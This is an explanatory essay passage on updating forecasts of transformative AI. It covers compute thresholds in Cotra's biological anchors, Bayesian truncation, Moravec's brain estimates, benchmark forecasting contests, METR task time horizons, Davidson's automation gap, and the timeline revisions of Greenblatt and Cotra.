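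Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem and a similar one about waiting for a bus to 61 students. Only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the chance at the next step rises, and nobody calculated a full set of probabilities correctly. Many students held one of these two chances fixed. Some kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80 percent however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10 percent, so they subtracted 10 percentage points from the overall chance for every empty drawer.

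Forecasters can make either mistake with compute. Holding the overall chance of success at 90 percent after the failures up to 1e30 would give the next OOM 7.5 percent, which is slightly too high. Holding each remaining OOM at 5 percent is a much larger error. It leaves only 60 percent for success at any level, so the probability that no amount suffices rises to 40 percent, almost three times the correct figure. Drawing the locked drawers helped a third of another 54 students solve the desk problem, but none of them managed to apply the method to the bus problem.

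The chance of success rises from one step to the next in these examples because the initial probabilities are equal. A failure raises the probability of every remaining level, but if the distribution falls steeply, the next level can still have a lower chance of success than the last one did. With initial probabilities of 40, 20 and 10 percent on the first three OOM, the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps failed, are 40, 33 and 25 percent. A forecaster therefore has to calculate the next step's chance from the actual distribution.

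A rising chance of success can keep people searching indefinitely. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who decides in each period which projects to fund, when at most one of them can succeed. They show that a search worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds, which may never happen. Developers who scale up compute have a stronger reason to stop, because at constant prices each OOM costs ten times as much as the one before. A run in the OOM above 1e30 costs a million times as much as one in the OOM above 1e24, but in the example it is only 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

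### Cotra's 2020 update

Cotra applied a soft truncation to all six of her hypotheses. She thought it unlikely that TAI would need only as much compute as AlphaStar, or a few OOM more, because some company would then probably have built it. She treated this as conclusive evidence against thresholds below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and as no evidence at all against thresholds above 1e27. Between the two, she interpolated in a straight line on the logarithmic scale:

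u(T) = (log₁₀ T − 23) / 4

A threshold of 1e25 FLOP is halfway along this line, so it keeps half its probability. At her 2020 prices, a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, which shows what she was assuming about companies.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of the run in 2020 | Share of probability kept | Implied chance that somebody would already have built TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 | $1 million | 0% | 100% |
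| 1e24 | $10 million | 25% | 75% |
| 1e25 | $100 million | 50% | 50% |
| 1e26 | $1 billion | 75% | 25% |
| 1e27 | $10 billion | 100% | 0% |

Cotra described the procedure as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update, and she used the straight line for convenience rather than estimating it. The zero probability below 1e23 applies only to 2020 algorithms, so a distribution for a later year could put some probability there.

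The procedure removed about 30 percent of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis, about 10 percent in the short-horizon hypothesis, and less than 5 percent in each of the others.

### How lost probability lowers a hypothesis's weight

After truncating a hypothesis's distribution, a forecaster rescales it so that it adds up to one again, which hides how badly the hypothesis did. Cotra warned that her plotting software did this automatically, so the lifetime distribution looked taller after losing its low end, even though the hypothesis had become less credible.

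The probability left in a hypothesis's distribution after truncation, before any rescaling, is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation, so Bayes' rule multiplies the hypothesis's weight by it. Suppose two hypotheses have weights of 50 percent each, and truncation removes 30 percent of the first one's probability and none of the second's. The products are 0.35 and 0.5, which rescale to weights of 41 and 59 percent. A forecaster who truncated both distributions but left the weights at 50 percent each would keep too much probability on low thresholds, because all the probability removed from the first hypothesis would be spread over that hypothesis's remaining thresholds.

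Truncating the combined distribution gives the same answer as truncating each hypothesis's distribution and then adjusting the weights, which provides a simple check on the result.

Cotra set her weights by judging how plausible each hypothesis was, taking the lost probability into account, rather than by calculating them from explicit starting values. She arrived at the following figures.

| Hypothesis | Probability removed | Final weight |
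|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 30% | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | About 10% | 20% |
| Genome | Under 5% | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Under 5% | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Under 5% | 15% |
| Evolution | Under 5% | 10% |
| None of the six | Not applicable | 10% |

She set the probabilities partly by working down from the hypotheses that needed the most compute. She gave 90 percent to the evolution hypothesis or one needing less compute, then 80 percent to the long-horizon hypothesis or one needing less, which left 10 percent for evolution. She saw the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default, since it assumes that developers find no shortcut to teaching a model long-term skills. She gave the medium-horizon hypothesis the most weight because she thought such shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, to hours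 or days.

Cotra's explanation of the 5 percent weight on the lifetime hypothesis does not fit her other numbers. She wrote that the update against the hypothesis was almost a factor of two, but a loss of 30 percent leaves 70 percent, which is a factor of only 1.4. Her final weights imply that, without the update, the hypothesis would have had about 7 percent if the factor was 1.4 and about 9 percent if it was two.

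Either way, the update changed the distribution very little. By the same backward calculation, it removed between 4 and 7 percent of the total probability and raised the weight on "none of the six" by less than one percentage point. Most of Cotra's probability was on thresholds so high that nothing companies had or had not done by 2020 could be evidence against them.

### Would a company already have built it?

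Cotra called her reason for the update an "efficient markets" argument. If TAI were affordable, she would expect some company to have trained it already, or at least models with a massive economic impact. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million, and AI companies would probably have spent much more on a single model if they had expected a large profit.

For most of the range from 1e23 to 1e27 FLOP, this argument relies on the absence of attempts rather than on models that were trained and fell short. By 2020, for example, no company had trained a model with 1e26 FLOP. The argument therefore works only if companies could tell in advance that a run of that size would be profitable.

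Companies can evidently leave affordable levels of compute unused for some time, perhaps longer than Cotra's straight line implies. By Epoch AI's comparison, Google's PaLM used roughly 1e24 FLOP in 2022, which would have cost about $10 million at Cotra's 2020 price. The first known model above 1e26 FLOP appeared only in 2025, so a large company could have bought as much compute as any known model of 2023 or 2024 used for under a billion dollars in 2020. Better algorithms account for much of what these models can do, and a run of that size might have disappointed its owner in 2020. Still, companies needed several years to discover what such runs were worth.

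Developers may also need time after the compute becomes affordable. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky doubts that TAI will come from one enormous training run. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first, attracting money and attention and producing data about how people work with AI. Developers would use these resources to build broader systems, until some combination of them could automate enough of science and technology to be transformative. If he is right, developers could have enough compute for many years before anyone built TAI.

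In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra expected her model to overestimate the chance of TAI in the very near term, around 2025, because datasets, robustness testing or regulation could cause delays even after the compute became affordable. If such delays were likely in 2025, they were also likely in 2020, so the absence of TAI in 2020 was weaker evidence against low thresholds than her update assumed. Her threshold is the compute that would suffice for someone who already had the necessary data and environments, so a failure caused by missing data is not evidence against a low threshold.

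One way to include these delays is to let u depend on how long a level of compute has been affordable. If developers take an average of τ years to turn sufficient compute into TAI, and are equally likely to succeed in any year, then

u = e^(−t/τ)

where t is the number of years since the level became affordable. With an average delay of ten years, a sufficient level would still be unused with probability 0.82 after two years and 0.37 after ten. With an average of five years, the figures are 0.67 and 0.14. Nobody has measured the delay, but a forecaster who writes down a value for it can at least see how strong an efficient-markets argument they are making.

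### The 2022 objection

In 2022, the AI researcher Rohin Shah published a post arguing that forecasters should not make updates they could have predicted. In the discussion under it, one participant withdrew support for Cotra's update against the lifetime hypothesis. The update had rested largely on two claims: that somebody would already have built TAI if the hypothesis were true, and that machine learning needs far more examples than a person does. PaLM was so capable that a different training method might have achieved much more with the same data and compute, so the obstacle to TAI could be the algorithm. Language models had also begun to learn new tasks from a few examples, which weakened the second claim.

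One reply questioned whether learning from a few examples was much evidence, since bees can do it with far smaller brains. Another defended Cotra's original weights by arguing that if so little training could produce a general long-term planner, evolution could easily have made bees and mice into planners, but it didn't. It added that human engineers usually aren't vastly better designers than evolution, though it conceded that this might be an exception. A third pointed out that language models learn from much more varied data than any person encounters, and that their training algorithm may be better than anything a brain can run, so biology need not be the standard.

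The objection succeeds only if researchers could have found the better training method in the few years that Cotra's threshold allows them for learning to use the methods of 2020. In that case, the threshold may have been low all along, and the lack of TAI in 2020 was weak evidence against a low threshold. If the method required a new idea, that idea would count as later algorithmic progress, so the threshold for 2020 algorithms was higher and Cotra was right to move probability away from small amounts of compute.

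The update has little effect on the weights. Reversing it entirely would raise the lifetime hypothesis from 5 percent to the 7 or 9 percent it would otherwise have had. Giving the hypothesis 30 percent would require positive evidence for it, beyond the weakness of the evidence against it.

### Moravec's threshold

Computers had already passed one famous brain-based threshold without producing human-level AI. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. He starts from the retina, which detects edges and movements at about a million points ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 1e14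 instructions per second.

Hans Moravec's estimates had risen over time. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of how his forecasts changed, begins with a figure of about 1e12 operations per second, which he first wrote up in 1974. His 1988 book *Mind Children* used 1e13 and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

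Yudkowsky presents Moravec as having forecast human-level AI for around 2010, but Moravec's 1988 book is less definite. In it he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In one heading he promised "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. In 1998 he doubted that anyone would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one human being when scientists needed it for physical simulations. He thought AI research would have to wait until the same power became cheap, so he expected sufficient hardware to go unused for AI for years, the opposite of an efficient-markets assumption.

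Moravec's threshold is also a speed, whereas Cotra's is a total amount of training compute. A machine running at Moravec's 1e14 operations per second for a billion seconds, roughly the time a person takes to grow up, would perform 1e23 operations, as many as AlphaStar used in training. The median of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis is four orders of magnitude higher. One of these comes from her higher estimate of the brain's speed, and the other three come from her adjustment for the inefficiency of machine learning.

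Yudkowsky concludes from the case that such numbers are useless for forecasting. The date of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, researchers' knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec predicted the available computing power well, but nobody could graph the other two. Yudkowsky compares the method to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and expecting human-level AI once engineers can supply 20 watts. He thinks brains and computers use computation as differently as they use energy.

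Karnofsky reads the same history more favourably. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he judges Moravec's forecast against what most people believed in 1988, that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. When he wrote the reply, Karnofsky's own median for TAI was about 2060. If that was right, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was several decades too early but still "impressively good" for a technology that nobody knew how to build. Expected dates have since moved closer to Moravec's. Most now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

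Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree partly about how much probability to put on the possibility that no amount of compute suffices. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong contender for TAI, given enough compute and a few decades of further innovation. He therefore treats the biological estimates as soft upper limits on the compute developers will need. If they are soft upper limits, passing one without achieving TAI is stronger evidence than passing a median would be, but only after developers have had time to use the compute.

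How much probability Moravec's threshold keeps depends heavily on when the delay starts. With an average delay of ten years, a threshold that became affordable in 2008 would have a 0.17 probability of still being unused in 2026. If the delay instead starts when cheap machines reach that speed, which *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted for the 2020s, the threshold keeps most of its probability.

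Forecasters have often responded to a failed threshold by proposing a larger one. Yudkowsky recalls someone who, in about 2006, added up the computation of all brains in evolutionary history, got more than 1e40 operations, and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thinks this repeated Moravec's mistake with a different number. Under Bayes' rule, ruling out a low threshold raises the probability of every higher threshold by the same factor, so it doesn't favor the number a forecaster proposes next over other higher thresholds.

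## Moving probability to lower thresholds after unexpected capabilities

Failed attempts rule out low thresholds but don't show which of the higher ones is right. An impressive result can move probability towards the lower of the remaining thresholds, but only if it was more likely under those than under the higher ones. Suppose a new model passes a difficult law exam. If someone who puts the threshold at 1e32 FLOP and someone who puts it at 1e38 were equally confident that it would pass, the result is not evidence for either view.

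### Why an expected result should change little

In a 2022 post, Rohin Shah complained about people who thought every new AI result should shorten his forecast. He wrote that they could not know which way a result should move a forecaster without knowing what the forecaster had expected.

The argument rests on conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

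A forecaster's current probability of H must equal the average of their probabilities after seeing E and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Anyone who expects the next model to make them more confident in a low threshold should therefore be more confident already.

In the 18-OOM example, once models up to 1e30 FLOP have fallen short, the chance that the threshold lies within the next three OOM is 21.4 percent. Suppose the forecaster thinks the next model has a 95 percent chance of passing some test if the threshold is in that range, and a 90 percent chance otherwise. The 21.4 percent then rises to 22.4 percent if the model passes and drops to 12 percent if it fails. A pass is about ten times as likely as a failure, so the rise and the fall cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster who expected rapid progress can therefore see one impressive result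 after another and barely change their estimate.

Shah reported only two major forecast changes. One came when OpenAI's Dota 2 system learned to play well with a standard training method, without the advances in breaking long tasks into parts that Shah had thought necessary. Shah took more than a year to find an explanation that fitted. The other came from reading Cotra's report.

A surprising result also gives the forecaster no reason yet to favour low thresholds if it had the same chance, say 2 percent, wherever the threshold lies. The forecaster does know that something in their picture of AI is wrong, and may need a new hypothesis.

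Some participants in the discussion accepted the rule but replied that results can still shift weight between Cotra's anchors. Few impressive abilities would do this, because people who favour the lifetime anchor and people who keep Cotra's original weights both expect models to get steadily better at short language tasks. They disagree about how soon models will plan and act over long periods, so one participant proposed watching for models that generalise from short tasks to long ones with unexpectedly little extra training. Even this is hard to judge, because Cotra's report already assumes some such generalisation and gives no predictions for models below the threshold.

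### Writing the predictions down first

Forecasters have to supply the missing predictions themselves. They choose the next scale, such as a run with ten times the effective compute, and what to measure. For each range of thresholds, they write down how probable each outcome would be if the true threshold were in that range. When the result arrives, they use its likelihood ratio to update the probabilities of the ranges.

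The invented predictions below are for the length of task, in human working time, that the new model completes in half of its attempts. "Otherwise" covers all higher thresholds and the possibility that no amount of compute suffices.

| Outcome | Probability if the threshold is within the next 3 OOM | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance that it is within 3 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
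| Under two days | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.2% |
| Two days to two weeks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 21.4% |
| Over two weeks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 45% |

The middle outcome would be a large advance on earlier models, but it would leave the forecast unchanged. Making the table in advance helps the forecaster resist reacting to that outcome. It also prevents them from deciding afterwards that their favourite hypothesis had predicted whatever happened.

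If the model can complete tasks longer than two weeks, the forecaster triples the probability of each of the next three orders of magnitude of compute, then rescales the distribution.

| Where the threshold lies | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| Next OOM (1e30 to 1e31) | 7.1% | 15% |
| Next three OOM (1e30 to 1e33) | 21.4% | 45% |
| The nine OOM above 1e33 | 64.3% | 45% |
| No amount suffices | 14.3% | 10% |

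The median falls from 1e37 to 1e34 FLOP. The probability that no amount of compute suffices returns to its initial 10 percent, so a single result with a likelihood ratio of three offsets the increase from six OOM of failure.

Forecasters can easily count the same surprise more than once. If a model does unexpectedly well on three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of three, multiplying the ratios gives 27 and raises a probability of 21.4 percent to 88 percent. That would be right only if the tests were independent, but scores on different tests tend to rise together, which is why Ho and colleagues could place 38 of them on a single scale. After the first surprise, the other two are no longer very surprising, so the combined ratio may be little more than three.

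Better algorithms may also explain a model's surprising abilities, in which case its effective compute was higher than the forecaster thought. Suppose developers turn out to have reached 1e31 effective FLOP rather than 1e30, still without TAI. The forecaster should then exclude one more OOM, which moves probability to higher thresholds and raises the probability of each remaining OOM from 7.1 to 7.7 percent. TAI may well arrive sooner because algorithms are improving faster, but the compute needed to train it with 2020 algorithms is no lower.

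### Benchmark scores against recorded forecasts

Researchers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. It recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

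| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The results on both MATH and MMLU were in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

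The MATH surprise depended heavily on timing. The record was about 7 percent until the model Minerva raised it to 50.3 percent on the date the forecasts were for. If that date had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider distribution might have covered the MMLU result but probably not the MATH result.

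These surprises are weaker evidence about the compute threshold than they seem. The contest's forecasters were not asked what scores they would expect if the threshold were low or high, so we know only that they gave the actual scores a small probability overall. If that probability were 2 percent under low thresholds and 1 percent under high ones, the likelihood ratio would be only two, however surprising the scores were. Both tests consist of short questions, and people with very different views of the threshold expected progress on them. The slow progress on altered images might even count against low thresholds, if TAI has to be reliable. Cotra still gave surprising benchmark results some weight when she revised her forecast that year.

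By the next summer, the best MATH score had reached 69.6 percent, while the 2021 forecasters had expected only 52 percent by 2025. But Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reported no great surprise. Steinhardt had published new forecasts after the first year's errors, and the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of those forecasts for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. As Shah's argument implies, the same MMLU score gave Hypermind's forecasters a reason to revise their views but gave Steinhardt almost none.

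Later forecasts have mostly been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, where forecasters underestimated the best score by 20 percentage points. A forecaster who shared those medians would have had little reason to update that year, even though models improved a great deal.

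### From short tasks to long ones

METR's task time horizon comes closer to the generalisation that would separate the anchors. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

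P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs, β is how sharply success falls off with length, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50 percent time horizon.

The horizon measures task difficulty. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task, or that it can do everything a person can do in two hours.

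| Model | Year | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

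This growth is evidence for low thresholds only if it took less compute than high thresholds would imply. METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs in training for each data point. A model that learned from short tasks and can now complete long ones would be evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis. If developers rewarded the model for completing long tasks during training, the long-horizon hypothesis would predict the same ability, and the likelihood ratio would be closer to one. Outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to tell which case applies.

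The trend in task length alone is weak evidence about the compute requirement, as a rough calculation shows. If the requirement grew in proportion to task length, a tenfold longer horizon would take ten times the effective compute. With the largest runs growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, which is more than enough. But if the leading models have gained little raw compute, as Anthropic's disclosures suggest for many of its own, the longer tasks appear to have needed less than a proportional increase. Even at the faster estimate of sixfold a year, better algorithms alone would not supply ten times the effective compute within a year.

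The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used time horizons to set a compute threshold directly. Its model estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group calls the method serviceable but very weak. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling takes less additional compute than the last, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. The group now prefers to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

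Measurement error further limits the evidence. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty. There were only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, that range represents over a year of progress, so this one measurement could not distinguish between hypotheses whose predictions differed by less than that.

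Equal multiples of task length also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed doubling times by less than 10 percent, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of growth at the present rate.

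A more serious problem is that the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed constant, the growth rate would still be informative, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

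METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, so models will probably succeed on such tasks even if the threshold for TAI is high. Comparable progress in judgment would be stronger evidence that the threshold is low.

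Time horizons at least let forecasters record predictions in advance. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a prediction she had made that January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. The horizon METR reported in November was about 40 hours, which is at her January 80th percentile and well below her March guess. In an informal poll, METR staff gave an average probability of 29 percent that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, so the outcome was a moderate surprise to them.

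Cotra also doubts that the measure will mean much for tasks longer than a few weeks. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take years are collections of shorter tasks. If AI systems could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the others and keep a project of any size moving. Then the ability to work for weeks would be strong evidence that the threshold is near. She thinks this arrangement probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

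### From partial to full automation

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy connects partial success to the full requirement through its gap of about 4 OOM between AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. If a model trained with C effective FLOP can do that 20 percent, then

full requirement = C × 10^g

where g is the gap in OOM. Suppose 1e30 FLOP turned out to be enough for 20 percent of tasks. With a gap of 4, the full requirement would be 1e34. Davidson considered anything from about 1 to 8 OOM plausible, which gives a range from 1e31 to 1e38.

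His model also sets requirements for automating other shares of tasks, as fixed multiples of the gap. The table shows how many more OOM would be needed to go from automating a given share of tasks to automating all of them.

| Share AI can perform | Gap of 1 OOM | Gap of 4 OOM | Gap of 8 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

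With a gap of 4, mistaking a 5 percent share for 20 percent would change the estimate by 1.4 OOM. The uncertainty in the gap changes it by 7 OOM.

The share of cognitive tasks that AI could take over is also hard to measure, because it includes tasks that companies could readily hand over to AI but haven't. Davidson estimated that AI able to take over 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. He inferred from the size of the AI market in 2023 that the share was below 1 percent.

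Davidson acknowledged that the size of the gap is a guess. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which implies about 5 OOM. He also extrapolated from human brains, which he described as heroic. A brain 10 percent larger goes with about five more IQ points, so a tenfold larger one might add 120, which seemed enough to cross the gap. If a tenfold larger model takes 100 times the compute to train, the gap is 2 OOM. Davidson also considered the possibility that short-horizon training suffices for the first 20 percent of tasks while the rest need long horizons, which would make the gap more than 5 OOM.

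Critics have also questioned the shape of the curve. A single gap parameter stretches the whole curve, so making the last tasks harder while holding the 20 percent point fixed makes the earliest tasks easier. If the gap widens from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude (OOM), the requirement for automating the first 5 percent of tasks falls by a factor of about 12. The real economy need not behave this way. Under this assumption, early automation of a few easy tasks could be evidence for a wide gap rather than for a low requirement for full automation. Observing 20 or 50 percent automation would be much more informative than observing 5 percent, and forecasters should include the whole range of gaps in their calculations.

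Davidson's most recent update came from partial automation of AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he concluded that AI was already much better at research than he had realised and was improving faster, and he moved strongly towards shorter timelines. He changed his view less on whether automated research would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back even the early gains. It is little evidence about whether the shortage would start to matter later, because a twofold speed-up now is about equally likely either way.

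### How far one year's evidence moved one forecaster

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the full automation of AI research and development a 25 percent chance of happening by the start of 2029 and a 50 percent chance by the start of 2033. He thought it plausible that much more reinforcement learning would bring METR's 50 percent horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered the two probabilities to 15 and 45 percent.

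He now thought the early date would probably require models to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time by the start of 2028. The horizon would have to double every 96 days to get there, and he expected it to double about every 170. Even once models could complete such tasks, he thought automating the engineering would probably take more than another year, with the rest of the research to follow. But the horizon had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 over the longer run, which made it less likely that progress would soon level off. He therefore saw steady progress as more likely even though very fast progress seemed less likely, and his probability for 2033 barely fell.

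Early in 2026 he reversed the first change. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little below 30 percent, or perhaps 26 percent in a more careful footnote. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, which he could have attributed to normal variation, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. AI systems he had set to work on two large software projects also completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. They could write tests for their own code and keep correcting it until it passed. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he put the 50 percent horizon at about 20 times METR's figure, when he had expected about four times.

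During the same period he saw evidence against shorter timelines. The systems made poor judgments about what to work on and when a result was good enough, and he thought their judgment was improving much more slowly than their other abilities. Little AI research consists purely of tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources.

The strength of each update is easier to see in odds. Going from 25 to 15 percent multiplies the odds by 0.53, and going from 15 to 26 percent multiplies them by 2.0, so the two changes almost cancel. A year of closely watched results therefore changed the odds by a factor of about two in either direction, less than the factor of three in the 18-OOM example. These are odds on a date, which also depends on investment and algorithms, so the evidence about the compute threshold alone is probably weaker still.

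The timing of releases partly explains the reversal. Greenblatt had considered an eight-hour horizon plausible for August 2025, but Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026, and that six-month delay had helped to nearly halve his odds. He also revised his estimate of the 2025 doubling time from 135 days to about three and a half months once he could include models from the end of the year. One reader of the 2025 post asked whether he was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible.

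A reversal does not mean that either update was a mistake. Conservation of expected evidence allows a forecast to change, as long as the forecaster could not have predicted the direction. If a forecast starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the question is settled. That is 0.19 for a starting probability of 25 percent. Greenblatt's changes of 10 and 11 percentage points contribute 0.02, so he should expect most of the movement still to come. He called his numbers unstable and said that another week of thought had just moved them moderately towards longer timelines.

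A single report can justify a larger change if the forecaster had thought its findings very unlikely. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had hardly changed. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they had all moved their forecasts to 2027 for AI that could replace the best human researchers. Even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had previously given only a 50 percent chance of this before 2029. They called METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "very unexpected". But the size of the surprise depends on where in METR's range the true speed-up lies and how much of it AI caused. Tadepalli puts AI's share at under half. A forecaster can allow for this by averaging the probability of METR's findings over those possibilities under each hypothesis, which usually brings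 the likelihood ratio closer to one.

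## The 2022 revision of the biological-anchors forecast

Greenblatt revised his forecasts because of what new models could and couldn't do. In August 2022, Cotra changed her odds by a larger factor than Greenblatt did in either of his revisions, but mostly because she had changed her mind about what TAI requires. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* lists her reasons roughly in order of importance, and only some of them concern how much compute TAI would take.

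### The old and new figures

In 2020 Cotra gave TAI about a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. These figures came from her model and were close to her overall view. She had chosen 2036 to check Karnofsky's 2016 claim that TAI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. In 2022 she raised her estimates to 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040.

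| Chance that TAI has arrived | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

The later dates moved furthest, so the forecast became narrower as well as earlier. The probability now rose from 10 to 60 percent over 24 years instead of 32.

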